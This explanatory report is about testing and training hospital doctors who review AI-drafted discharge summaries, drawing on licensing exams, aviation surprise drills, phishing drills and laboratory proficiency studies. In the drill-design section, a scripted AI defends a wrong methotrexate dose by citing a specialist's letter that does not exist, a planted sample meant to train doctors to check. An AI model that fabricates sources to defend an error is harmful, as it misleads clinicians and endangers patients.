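| 100 | 84 | 2% | 2% |

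On a test with ten errors and a pass mark of eight, the weaker doctor is more likely to pass than fail. If candidates were split evenly between the two kinds of doctor, 36% of those who passed would be the weaker kind. Raising the mark to nine fails more of the weaker doctors, but also a quarter of the good ones. Only a longer test would both pass fewer weaker doctors and fail fewer good ones.

A hospital that can plant only ten errors at once could use them to decide who needs more training or who goes on to a longer test. It could also plant forty or a hundred errors over several weeks. In either case, a doctor has to stay at the required level until the next test.

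### When one failure should be enough

Under the scoring described so far, a doctor could make up for missing a lethal dose by catching several wrong stop dates. Some mistakes should not be offset this way. Buckendahl and Davis-Becker (2012), in *Evaluating the Appropriateness and Use of Domain Critical Errors*, examine licensing exams in which one such mistake fails the candidate regardless of other marks. They suggest reserving this rule for errors that nobody could correct in practice. For example, a dentist can't undo drilling the wrong tooth but can usually correct an imperfect preparation of the right one.

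Peh and colleagues define a serious failure more strictly for AI-assisted work. A failure is serious only if it meets four conditions. It must appear in the finished work or in the record of how the person used the AI, and it must be likely to mislead the recipient or harm the organisation. An examiner must be able to point to it, and it must be something a competent person working without AI would almost never do. Pasting a patient's record into an unapproved chatbot to get a summary could qualify, even if the summary is perfect. The last condition prevents candidates from excusing an error on the grounds that the AI often makes it.

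Signing a daily dose of methotrexate should count by both definitions. But under the rule, a single answer can decide the whole exam, and single answers are unreliable. Suppose the test includes ten errors in high-risk drugs, and missing any one of them means failure. A doctor who catches 75% of such errors fails 94% of the time, as the hospital would want, but one who catches 98% still fails 18% of the time. If the test includes only three such errors, the stronger doctor fails 6% of the time, but the weaker one passes 42% of the time.

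The hospital could instead give anyone who misses a case a second set of ten, and fail only those who miss a case in that set too. The 98% doctor would then fail about 3% of the time and the 75% doctor about 89%. This requires a second set of cases and more of the candidate's time.

Peh and colleagues had a similar problem when they graded simulated candidates. With one task per skill, a candidate who made a single careless mistake failed the whole test. Using two shorter tasks per skill prevented this, but a candidate who leaked private information still failed in that area.

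Disagreement between examiners is another source of wrong failures. In the dental exams that Buckendahl and Davis-Becker studied, an error counted only if at least two of three examiners saw it independently. This rule helps where examiners must judge quality, as with a badly shaped filling. It helps much less with a planted error, because everyone can see that the doctor missed it and the doubt is about whether the miss was bad luck.

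In practice, the rule may decide few results by itself. On the dental exam with the most failures, 84% of those who failed had made minor errors as well as a critical one, and only 8% failed solely because of a single critical error.

The rule also gives candidates a reason to be overcautious. Americans who read Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer, must pass a ten-slide test every year with at least 90 points out of 100. A pathologist whose only mistake is calling a normal slide cancerous scores 90 and passes, but one whose only mistake is calling a cancerous slide normal scores 85 and fails. *False-Positive Papanicolaou (PAP) Test Rates in the College of American Pathologists* (Crothers, Booth and colleagues, 2014) compared answers from this test with those from an earlier programme without the penalty. The rate of false alarms rose from 1.0% to 1.4% on ordinary normal slides. It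 didn't rise for negative slides overall, and among pathologists it fell, perhaps because many of them could see a colleague's reading first. The effect seems real but small, and a limit on false alarms would restrain it.

The penalty has not led to mass failures either. In 2025, 97% of 8,535 people passed, according to the *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* from CMS, the US agency that oversees the test. The pass rate was 84% among the 183 pathologists who worked without a colleague to screen the slides first.

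### Fairness and legal challenge

A candidate who fails may lose pay or a job, so the hospital must be able to show that the test treats people equally. Comparing pass rates between groups isn't enough, because the groups may differ in skill. Peh and colleagues recommend comparing people with the same total score, and for AI-assisted work they single out language background, field of work and previous access to AI tools.

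Suppose that among doctors with similar total scores, 80% of native speakers catch an omission visible only in a long handwritten note, compared with 60% of other doctors. The odds of catching it are 4 to 1 for native speakers and 1.5 to 1 for the others, a ratio of about 2.7. The *Mantel-Haenszel procedure* pools such ratios across all levels of total score. A pooled ratio far from one is a reason to review the case, but it doesn't prove that the case is unfair, because reading such notes may be part of the job. A single hospital will rarely have enough doctors for this analysis, so several would have to share their results.

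The same evidence is useful if a candidate sues. *Practice Analysis*, an older chapter on licensing exams, reports that American courts have often used the testing profession's standards, which aren't law, to judge whether an employer validated a test properly. Under those standards, an analysis of the job is the main basis for a licensing exam's content. Buckendahl and Davis-Becker likewise consider a licensing body's first line of defence to be evidence that the skill matters in the job, but they leave open how the body would defend failing someone over one critical error.

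Before anyone sits the test, the hospital should therefore write down which errors count as serious, how it arrived at the tolerable error rate, who chose the pass mark, and how often a competent doctor would fail by chance. It should also offer an appeal to someone who didn't mark the test. The record will be more convincing if the people who chose the pass mark aren't also responsible for filling the rota.

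## Designing drills that stay as hard as the real event

The hospital's pass mark assumes that doctors do about as well on the ward as in the test. This assumption is weakest for rare events, such as the AI defending a wrong dose or going down halfway through a summary. Because they are rare, doctors have to get most of their practice from drills. A drill that uses real patient records can still be easier than the event, because the person running it can remove much of the difficulty.

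### What makes a drill easier

Suppose a trainer announces that the AI will fail at two o'clock on Tuesday and that six doctors will write summaries from the record until three. The doctors read the procedure beforehand, colleagues cover their wards, and the summaries go in the bin afterwards. The doctors have five advantages they wouldn't have in a real outage.

| Advantage in the drill | What the designer can do |
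|---|---|
| They know that something will happen | Vary when it happens, and run some sessions in which nothing does |
| They know which fault to expect | Draw it from a list and keep it secret |
| They face one fault at a time | Add a second problem to some sessions |
| They have attention to spare | Include the usual workload, phone calls and interruptions |
| They lose nothing by failing | Require another session after a failure |

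A drill designer has almost full control over which faults occur, how many occur, and how busy people are. People who enter a training room expect trouble, and that is harder to prevent. A drill also cannot reproduce the harm to a patient, and making doctors' jobs or bonuses depend on the result would give them a reason to game it.

Small signals can also reveal that an emergency is coming. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had pilots sort spoken numbers into odd and even during simulated emergencies. The numbers always began shortly before the emergency, so the researchers added other sequences with no emergency. If a hospital trainer appears in the doorway before each outage, the trainer should also appear on days without one.

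The choice of fault matters, as well as keeping it secret. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* describes a search of NASA's incident files for business jets that abandoned a take-off at high speed. Engine trouble caused only two of the 175 cases, although engine failure on take-off is a standard exercise. In *Are Airlines Training Pilots for the Real World?*, the retired airline pilot Abend points out that real emergencies can also combine several failures, whereas airlines have long trained for one at a time.

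### Practised emergencies in unfamiliar forms

In 2013, Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether pilots could use what they had practised when an emergency took an unfamiliar form. They gave eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots, nine captains and nine first officers, three emergencies in a realistic 747 simulator: a stall, in which the wings lose lift; wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, near the ground; and an engine failure on take-off.

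All eighteen pilots responded correctly when these emergencies occurred as they do in training. They frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies occurred in unfamiliar ways, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's account, *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* reports that their responses were also slower, and some pilots couldn't tell what kind of emergency they were in. Geven concluded that pilots have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, which predictable drills don't let them practise.

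Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, criticises the experiment's method. The researchers told the pilots that nobody was assessing their personal skills, which may have reduced their effort. Each pilot also flew with a colleague who acted only when asked, although real crews solve problems together. These conditions probably explain poor performance overall better than they explain the gap between familiar and unfamiliar versions, although a passive colleague may be a greater handicap when the situation is confusing.

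A larger drop appeared in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, which put airline pilots in a 737 simulator. Kinney reports that 73% used the correct stall recovery on the first attempt, and that instructors then trained everyone to proficiency. Later, a strong tailwind stalled the aircraft during an approach, before the point where the pilots had been led to expect trouble, and only 22% recovered correctly. The surprise stall also happened during a different flying task, so surprise may not explain the whole drop.

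In Kinney's own experiments, students, private pilots and commercial pilots performed worse in unexpected engine failures and stalls than in expected ones. Those who performed poorly weren't more physically aroused, and when the stall was unexpected, their eye movements suggested they hadn't recognised it. This supports Geven's emphasis on recognition more than the idea that people panic.

### Practising without knowing the fault

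An experiment at Delft University of Technology, published in 2018, tested whether less predictable practice helps. The researchers split 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten, mostly at random, but moved three to balance experience. The pilots had to learn to handle a light aircraft with two propellers. When one engine fails, the other pushes the aircraft to one side, and below about 80 knots the controls can no longer counteract full power from the working engine. Adding power at low speed can therefore make things worse.

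Both groups of pilots flew fourteen practice runs with engine or rudder failures. The predictable group knew which failure was coming and what to do, and repeated each exercise before moving on. The other group knew only that something would go wrong. Their exercises alternated, and the wind, the timing of the failure and which side it affected varied. After each new failure, the researchers explained it and these pilots tried a different version.

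The surprise test took place at another airport, with a shorter runway and trees beyond it. The right engine gradually lost power, the left one faltered briefly, and then the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four in the predictable group lost control in the air. As the aircraft slowed to 80 knots, that group used an average of 56% of full throttle on the good engine, compared with 19% in the varied group.

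Control tests make other explanations less likely. In one, an instrument wrongly showed the aircraft losing speed, a problem unrelated to the practice, and the groups did not differ significantly. They also did not differ in how much their manual flying improved from before the practice to after it. With about ten pilots per group, these tests could have missed moderate differences, but probably not one large enough to explain why one group had nine safe landings and the other had two.

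During practice, the varied group took longer to identify the failures. An instructor who judged the two courses by the practice sessions might have chosen the worse one. The practice lasted only half an hour and the surprise test came soon after, so the experiment doesn't show how long the advantage lasts.

### Surprise, shock and urgency

Later simulator work supports these findings only partly, because it mostly addresses a different question. Chen and colleagues distinguish *surprise*, the response to something unexpected, from *startle*, the stress response to something sudden and threatening. Twenty-six pilots each flew eight scenarios, including a lightning strike, a blank flight display and cargo sliding towards the tail. Pilots who reported more startle were slower at a task that involved sorting spoken numbers, but surprise had no significant association with speed. The task measures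 spare mental capacity, and a pilot can sort numbers quickly while misunderstanding the emergency, so the result doesn't contradict the 747 experiment. It also suggests that a drill can be unpredictable without loud alarms.

In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested 27 trainees in a familiar single-engine simulator. The trainees strayed further from their set course, height and speed during an unexpected stall than during an unexpected instrument failure. Among 25 trainees in a less familiar twin-engine simulator, the difference between an engine failure and an instrument failure was much larger. Peng and colleagues conclude that familiarity reduces the effect of urgency. But the urgent event also changed between the experiments, and a stall or engine failure pushes an aircraft off course whoever is flying it. The experiments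 give some reason to include urgent events in drills, but they don't test whether varied practice helps.

### Realism of appearance and realism of the decision

A drill can look real without requiring the decision that makes the event hard. The 747 simulator closely resembled a real cockpit, but pilots doing the standard exercises in it didn't have to recognise the emergency themselves. The Delft simulator resembled no real aircraft, since it combined a jet's cockpit and a 747-style flight display with the handling of a small propeller plane. Yet changing what the pilots knew beforehand made a large difference to how they landed.

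A decision in a drill is realistic if people get the same information as in the real event, have to work out for themselves what is wrong, and have the same options and time. The drill's appearance matters where it affects one of these. A printed draft and record may be enough to practise spotting a wrong dose, and a conversation may be enough to practise deciding whom to call in an outage. Neither is enough if doctors normally miss the error because the lab result is four screens away, or overlook a small warning that the AI has lost its connection.

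The hospital can check a cheap paper version of the drill by having a dozen doctors do both the paper version and a full simulation, using different but similar cases. If the doctors fail on the same kinds of case for the same reasons, the paper version is good enough for practising those cases. It is not good enough if they catch every error on paper but miss half the errors on the ward's software.

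### Rating how hard a drill is

Once drills vary, the hospital needs to know whether a better result came from better doctors or an easier drill. Organisations have the same problem when they send staff *simulated phishing* emails, which are harmless imitations of the messages criminals use to steal passwords. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists simulated emails with click rates from 3.2% to 49.3%. A company could cut its click rate sharply just by sending a less convincing email.

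The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) describes a two-part scale for rating how hard a phishing email is for people to detect. The rater first counts cues, such as spelling mistakes, disguised links and threats, using a list of 23 kinds and counting every repeat. Up to eight cues is "few", nine to fourteen is "some", and fifteen or more is "many". Fewer cues make an email harder to detect.

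The other part is *premise alignment*, or how well the email's story fits the recipients' work. The rater gives 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points for each of five elements: whether it imitates a workplace process (*E*₁), its relevance to the recipients' jobs (*E*₂), its fit with current events (*E*₃), worry about not clicking (*E*₄), and previous training or warnings about such emails (*E*₅). Training makes detection easier, so its points count against the total:

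*Alignment* = *E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ − *E*₅

A total of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 medium, and 18 or more strong.

| Cues | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

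Suppose an email with ten cues tells doctors that a discharge summary has bounced and asks them to log in. If it scores 8, 6, 2 and 6 on the first four elements, minus 4 for training, its alignment is 18 and it is rated very difficult. If the hospital then warns everyone about this trick, the training score rises to 8, the alignment falls to 14, and the email becomes moderately difficult. Removing two spelling mistakes, leaving eight cues, would make it very difficult again. Because the ratings depend on judgment and have sharp boundaries, they are better for comparing drills roughly than for adjusting scores precisely.

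A hospital could rate AI drafts in a similar way, by counting the visible signs of an error and judging how well the wrong draft fits the patient. A tenfold overdose beside the correct dose would be easy to spot, while a plausible dose that is wrong only because of last night's kidney result would be hard. The Phish Scale's cutoffs are meant for emails, so the hospital would have to set its own and check whether doctors miss more of the errors it rates as hard.

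### What phishing drills have taught people

Phishing drills avoid most of the advantages listed above. The email arrives unannounced during real work, and the drill costs almost nothing. Yet large field trials suggest that people learn little from the drills.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training that appeared when someone fell for a simulated email didn't make employees more resistant, and it could make them more susceptible. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of ten campaigns over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation. It concluded that the training had limited value. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*, which reports on the researchers' conference talk, gives a reduction of only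 1.7%. Some earlier studies found remarkable improvements, but one of the trial's researchers, quoted by SC Media, said many of them were controlled laboratory tests.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) suggests why this might happen. It analyzes records of 19,341 staff across 17 campaigns at a large American university. Those who clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for the others. Some people are more likely to click, whatever happened last time. After adjusting for such differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking once, and seeing the training page that follows, raises the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, or an eighth to two thirds of the raw gap. Their conclusion that most repeat clicking reflects stable differences between people fits the lower estimate better.

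The effect was stronger when consecutive emails used similar tricks. It largely disappeared when the training page urged people to report suspicious emails, appealed to emotion, or used a rule of thumb. Pages that marked up the suspicious parts of the email made the effect slightly worse. People who engaged with the page were more likely to click again than people who dismissed it, perhaps because they had learned that clicking had no consequences.

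The pages were not randomly assigned, and with only 17 campaigns, the effects of a page are hard to separate from those of its email. The findings are therefore better treated as ideas to try than as rules. The trials do show that a realistic drill can measure a weakness without correcting it, so the hospital should plan the follow-up as carefully as the drill.

### Two drills for work with AI

The hospital could run both drills in a copy of the ward's software, with fictional patients based on real cases. Doctors would know that they were in a drill, unlike in tests disguised as ordinary work. They wouldn't know which kind of drill it was. Out of every six sessions, two could contain wrong drafts, two an outage, one both and one neither. The order should be random, and doctors shouldn't know the proportions.

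| | The AI is confidently wrong | The AI is unavailable mid-task |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The doctor opens a draft that states a serious error as fact | The AI stops during a summary, or silently loses the lab results |
| Hidden | Whether there are errors, how many, and where | When it fails, how, and whether it will come back |
| Varies | Kind of error, plausibility, the AI's defence of it, interruptions | Moment of failure, patients, warning message, other problems |
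| Time limit | 50 minutes for ten drafts | 60 minutes until five patients are due to leave |
| Score | Serious errors caught and correctly fixed; sound drafts wrongly changed | Unsafe summaries sent; urgent cases handled in time; time taken to notice a silent failure |
| Debrief | How to find the error and whom to tell, then a new version | What to do first and what can wait, then a new version |

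In the drill with wrong drafts, the number of errors should range from zero to three, so that a doctor who finds one can't know whether there are more. As in the hospital's test, errors have to be more common than on the ward. The hospital should also script the AI's answers to likely questions. If a doctor asks why the methotrexate is daily, for example, the AI could cite a specialist's letter that doesn't exist. A doctor who accepts this without opening the record fails, as does one who replaces the wrong frequency with another wrong one. Doctors get the usual five minutes per draft, including interruptions.

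For the outage drill, suppose a summary takes 15 minutes to write by hand. Five would take 75 minutes, so the doctor can't finish before the patients leave. The doctor has to decide who can safely wait, who can go home with a short medicines list from the pharmacist, and whether to use the half-written draft still on the screen. Delaying a patient safely should count as a success, because doctors will learn to rush if the score rewards only finished summaries. In the drill where the AI loses the lab results without any alert, its drafts should look as tidy as usual, with clues only where the real software would show them.

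Doctors may react faster in the drill than on the ward. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* cites David Woods, a systems engineer, who notes that a response that takes a pilot five to ten seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in flight. The hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a doctor who noticed a failure within two minutes in the drill would notice one as quickly on the ward.

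Every doctor should get a debrief, because even those who caught everything may have been lucky or raised too many false alarms. The trainer first asks what the doctor noticed and when, to distinguish someone who never saw the problem from someone who saw it and chose the wrong response. The trainer then explains the fault, agrees with the doctor on a specific action for next time, such as calling the pharmacist and reporting the draft, and runs a different version of the drill. This follows the Delft practice sessions, where pilots faced each failure before hearing the explanation and then tried it in a new form.

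The hospital shouldn't use these drills alone to decide who may sign drafts. Wrong-draft sessions average 1.5 errors each, so a doctor would need about 27 of them to see as many errors as the forty in the hospital's longer test. Drills are more useful for practising rare events and for finding out which ones most doctors handle badly. If eight in ten doctors overlook the lost lab results, the hospital should make the warning bigger before it retrains anyone.

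### Stress, cost and fair comparison

Surprise drills need not be frightening, though managers might object that they upset people, take too much time, and treat candidates differently. In the Delft experiment, both groups rated the practice highly enjoyable, and the varied group found the later emergencies less surprising. A hospital can tell doctors in advance that drills contain hidden faults, let them stop at any time, and keep practice results out of disciplinary files. It doesn't need sudden alarms or public criticism, which add shock without making the fault harder to recognise.

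Varying a drill doesn't necessarily make it longer. The two Delft groups spent about the same time flying, and much of the difference between them was in the order of the exercises and what the pilots knew. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, and the airline KLM designed training for startled pilots to fit the time and equipment of a normal recurrent session, then tried it with forty pilots. For the hospital, the main extra requirement is expert time to write and check new cases. The hospital can't prepare for everything. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that nobody can train pilots for every possible event, so pilots also need to be able to adapt. A modest set of faults that differ in important ways is probably a better use of the experts' time than hundreds of cases that differ only in the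 patient's name.

If one doctor gets a drill with an obvious overdose and another gets one with a subtle omission, their scores aren't comparable. Using the same script for everyone would solve this only until doctors shared it. The hospital can instead standardise the difficulty by giving each doctor the same number of easy, moderate and hard faults over a series of sessions, with the same workload and marking rules but different cases. Cases with the same difficulty rating won't match perfectly, so some differences between doctors' scores will still be due to luck, which is acceptable when the scores are used to decide what someone should practise next.

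## How gaming of a skill test shows in the results

Doctors have little reason to game the hospital's drills, because the results only affect what they practise next. They have more reason to game the test that decides who may sign summaries alone. A doctor who fails has to wait for a second reader every afternoon, and the ward has one fewer person who can sign alone. Some doctors and managers will look for ways to get a pass without any improvement in checking, and many of those ways break no rule.

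### Six ways to pass without more skill

The first way to game the test is to rehearse known cases. If doctors hear that the test always includes a missing blood thinner, they can look for blood thinners and ignore everything else. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, distinguishes two forms of such preparation in American schools. *Reallocation* means spending more time on topics the test covers and less on the rest, which is sensible if the tested topics matter more. *Coaching* exploits incidental features of the questions. Over four years, New York's seventh-grade maths tests included five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation, and four of them asked for the largest of four powers of ten with different multipliers. Pupils could pick the number with the biggest exponent, and break ties by the number in front, without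 knowing what an exponent is.

People may also take special care only when they know they are being tested. *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing* (Peterson and Gaensslen, 2001) describes a survey which found that some medical laboratories ran test samples more than once, gave them to a chosen analyst, or waited until the equipment was working at its best. Most people are more careful when someone is watching, and this isn't dishonest in itself. But American rules now require laboratories to sign a statement that they gave the sample no special treatment, and it is dishonest to sign it after taking extra care.

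Someone else may also do the candidate's work. Peterson and Gaensslen mention evident collusion among small laboratories in doctors' offices in one area. An American laboratory that deliberately sends its test sample to another laboratory loses its certification. Getting help from an AI is just as dishonest if the rules forbid it. If no rule covers AI use and the job allows it, a candidate who uses AI is behaving normally, and the examiner is responsible for dealing with a high AI floor.

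A candidate who retakes the test until they pass by luck is also being honest if the rules allow it. The employer makes the mistake of recording only the successful attempt.

Managers can raise the pass rate by keeping weak candidates from taking the test. Suppose 24 of the hospital's 30 doctors would pass, a rate of 80%. If managers hold back four of the other six, the rate becomes 24 out of 26, or 92%. Holding them back is reasonable if those four don't sign alone in the meantime, because it protects patients, but reporting the higher rate as the result of better training would be misleading. Peterson and Gaensslen cite two studies that attributed some of the improvement in laboratories' results to poor performers dropping out.

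Finally, candidates can avoid committing to an answer. A doctor who writes "confirm dose with pharmacist" may be right to be unsure. But if the marking scheme ignores such answers, a doctor who commits to an answer on only 20 of 40 errors and gets 19 right scores 95%, despite catching fewer than half of the errors. The hospital should count noncommittal answers separately and check whether the doctor queries as many drafts on the ward.

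Someone cheats if they knowingly break a rule or misrepresent who did the work, but a score can be just as inflated without cheating. For example, a doctor who remembers last year's cases may score too high by the same amount as one who bought them from a colleague.

### Higher scores, weaker evidence

Suppose each doctor's score is the sum of skill, *S*, and preparation that helps only on the test, *P*, and that the two are independent. The correlation between score and skill is then

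*r* = √(Var(*S*) / (Var(*S*) + Var(*P*)))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much doctors differ. If skill has a variance of 1 and preparation a variance of 0.25, the correlation is √(1/1.25), or 0.89. If some doctors then start preparing heavily while others don't, the variance of preparation might rise to 3. The correlation falls to √(1/4), or 0.50.

Meanwhile, the results look better. Suppose skill and preparation follow bell curves, and half of the doctors pass at first. About 85% of those who pass have above-average skill. Extra preparation then raises scores by an average of one standard deviation of skill, without changing how well anyone checks drafts. With the same pass mark, 69% of doctors now pass, but only about 61% of them have above-average skill.

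If weaker doctors prepare the most, because they have the most to fear, the correlation falls further. If preparation raises everyone's score by the same amount, the correlation doesn't change, but a fixed pass mark becomes easier to reach.

### Laboratories that knew which samples were tests

The best evidence on whether people take special care when they know they are being tested comes from drug and clinical laboratories. An examiner can send a laboratory the same sample twice, once openly as a test and once disguised as a patient's specimen, so a difference in results can't be due to a harder sample.

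In 1973 and 1975, the US Center for Disease Control (CDC), as it was then called, sent laboratories urine samples as an announced test, while hospital administrators and doctors submitted an identical set as ordinary patients' specimens. Wherever both results were available, laboratories detected a larger share of the drugs in the samples they knew were tests.

A 1985 study covered 13 laboratories that each received 100 disguised samples a year from 1973 to 1981. The disguised samples produced fewer correct answers and more *false negatives* (drugs that were present but missed) than the CDC's announced tests. Results on disguised samples didn't improve significantly over those years, even though methods advanced. Another analysis of the CDC's data, for 1973 to 1980, found that 36% to 60% of laboratories' answers were correct on disguised samples, compared with 100% on announced ones. A third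 analysis, which also covered blood lead and routine blood chemistry, found that scores were 27 percentage points lower on disguised samples than on announced ones.

These figures are striking, but they don't independently confirm one another. Peterson and Gaensslen explain that nearly all the early comparisons used data from the same few government programmes.

*Status of drugs-of-abuse testing in urine*, which reports a 1987 study, suggests that laboratories may have done poorly in earlier work because examiners marked them wrong for missing drugs at concentrations below those their methods could detect. This could explain low scores in general, but it shouldn't produce a gap between announced and disguised samples, because the same method should miss the same drug in both. However, the laboratory may have used different methods. Peterson and Gaensslen note that when a customer doesn't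 specify a test, the laboratory may choose a cheaper and less sensitive one. Part of the gap may therefore reflect what the customer ordered, and an examiner has to place the same order both times to find out.

In *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) describe a pilot study with 50 volunteer commercial laboratories. They added drugs to clean urine at concentrations typical of casual use, left some samples drug-free, and sent samples both openly and in disguise. The disguised samples led to more apparent false negatives than the open ones, but the researchers had significant trouble running the disguised tests and comparing the two sets of results.

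Later studies found much smaller gaps. The American Association for Clinical Chemistry's 1987 study reported 99.2% accuracy, but critics objected that the laboratories knew they were being tested. The association repeated the study in 1989 with disguised samples and found 97% accuracy and no false positives. Laboratories missed drugs about three times as often, with the false negative rate rising from 0.8% to 2.36%. The laboratories in the 1987 study already took monthly proficiency tests and received regular training, so these results may not apply to less closely supervised laboratories.

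The gap was also tiny in HIV testing. In a 1988 US Army study, laboratories were right on 100% of announced samples and 99.6% of disguised ones. In a 1996 study, laboratories tested each of nearly 7,000 specimens twice, once announced and once disguised. They got 14 wrong only when disguised, nine only when announced, and two both times. If disguise had no effect, a gap of five or more would still arise by chance about 40% of the time.

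A small average gap can hide serious problems at a few laboratories. A 1996 study of 22 laboratories that measured lead in blood found that most did about equally well on announced and disguised samples. But six scored above the 80% pass mark on announced samples and below it on disguised ones, and two of those six had gaps of more than 35 percentage points.

Disguised samples can also reveal mistakes in parts of the work that an announced test doesn't cover. In the 1970s, one hospital laboratory resubmitted old samples as patients' specimens. The measurements were about as accurate as on known samples, but staff had misidentified specimens and lost reports. The equivalent mistake with AI-assisted summaries would be checking a draft carefully against the wrong patient's record, which an announced test can't catch if it supplies the right record.

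Peterson and Gaensslen think that better technology and higher standards probably narrowed the gap, but add that some studies were too small to detect one. So an employer can't assume that its own gap is 27 points, or zero. A gap can help the employer choose a remedy. If doctors catch nine in ten errors in an announced test and seven in ten when the errors are disguised, they already know how to find most of them, so fewer interruptions would probably help more than another course.

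### School scores that a second test did not confirm

If pupils have really learned more, their scores should also rise on another test of the same subject. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, checked this in a large, poor, unnamed American school district. The district had replaced one commercial test with another after 1986. Four years later, the researchers gave the old test to a sample of classes.

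| Test | Median school's score in third-grade maths |
|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 | 4.25 |
| New test, 1987 | 3.7 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test given again, 1990 | 3.8 |

The scores are grade equivalents, in which 0.1 is roughly one month of schooling. Scores fell when the district introduced a new test and recovered within four years. The district's results did not show that pupils had fallen about four months behind on the old test, which their teachers no longer prepared them for. Pupils who took both tests in 1990 had a median score at the 67th national percentile on the district's test and the 51st on the old one. A different group scored 15 percentile points lower on a test that covered the same content as the district's but used different question formats.

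To check whether pupils had tried less hard on tests that didn't count, Koretz and colleagues gave some pupils a parallel version of the district's own test, also with nothing at stake. Their scores were within two percentile points of their official results, so lack of effort probably explains little of the difference. The evidence was weaker for reading. Scores on the old test had fallen by about four months since 1986, but pupils who took both tests in 1990 did almost equally well on each.

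*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, objects that the evidence is thin and relies heavily on this one study of an unidentified district and unidentified tests. This is fair criticism of the 1991 study, since outsiders can't check what was on the tests. But Koretz's later paper describes similar results from Kentucky, which rewarded and punished schools according to their scores. State law required Kentucky's tests to follow the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, so the two should have measured similar things. After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on the national one. After three years, gains in maths were about four times as large on the state test as on the national one. Studies of several states found that such gaps were common but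 not universal.

A test can rank schools well and still be a poor guide to whether they are improving. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, compared schools' results on high-stakes and low-stakes tests. The average correlation between the two was 0.88 for scores but only 0.45 for year-to-year gains. For gains, it was 0.71 in Florida, 0.17 in Virginia and −0.02 in Chicago. Some of the weakness is probably noise, because a year's gain is a small difference between two imprecise scores. For the same reason, a hospital can't assume that a rise in this year's average score means reviewing has improved, even if it has shown that its high scorers are better reviewers.

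### Professionals who used AI to pass

AI has made it much easier to get outside help on a test, and professionals have used it to pass tests their employers or professions require. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reports that the accounting firm KPMG fined an Australian partner A$10,000 for cheating on an internal course about AI and made the partner retake the test. The partner had uploaded training materials to an AI tool to help answer a question. Australia's corporate regulator said it had confirmed the incident with the firm. Outlook Business' *KPMG Australia Partner Fined $7,000 for Using AI to Cheat in Training* reports that the partner was a registered company auditor who took the course in July 2025. KPMG also caught 27 other employees, all more junior, misusing AI in internal tests during the same financial year.

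The partner broke the firm's policy, but the test may also have been poor, since a question that an AI can answer from the course manual has a high AI floor. KPMG's count of 28 cases doesn't establish how common such cheating is or whether it is increasing. International Accounting Bulletin reports that the firm had introduced stronger monitoring, which would uncover more cases even if behaviour stayed the same. The problem also predates AI. KPMG Australia (2021) disclosed a US$450,000 penalty from the American audit regulator after staff had shared answers to training tests.

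The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, the world's largest accounting body, ended remote exams in late 2025 because its safeguards couldn't keep up with cheating methods. Candidates can also cheat at in-person exams. In November 2026, the top scorer in South Korea's tax accountant exam confessed to photographing the questions with a miniature camera, sending them to an AI and reading the answers on a smartphone. IANS's *Top scorer in tax accountant exam turns himself in over AI-assisted cheating* (2026) reports that he got 159 of 160 first-round questions right and admitted to using the same method on an exam for public accountants. The government has since begun investigating the 2026 exams for 528 categories of national qualification, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea widens AI exam cheating probe as fairness concerns grow nationwide* (2026).

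The man's unusually high marks had made people suspicious before the confession. High marks alone wouldn't have been proof, because someone has to come first every year. A candidate who used the same camera but deliberately got thirty questions wrong would have attracted much less attention, so looking for extreme scores will mostly catch people who cheat carelessly.

### Telling gaming from innocent causes

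Each sign of gaming has an innocent explanation, which is often the more likely one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates let an AI answer for them, and a check for implausible speed flags 40 of the 50. If the check also flags one in ten of the 950 honest candidates, 95 of the 135 people flagged are honest. The hospital should treat a flag as a reason to retest someone, not as grounds for punishment.

A comparison group makes it easier to interpret gains that disappear on new cases. Suppose doctors who have taken the test before catch 92% of errors in the old cases and 74% in new ones, a drop of 18 points. The new cases could be harder. But if doctors who have seen neither set catch 76% of errors in the old cases and 73% in the new ones, the new cases are only about three points harder, and familiarity probably accounts for the other 15 points.

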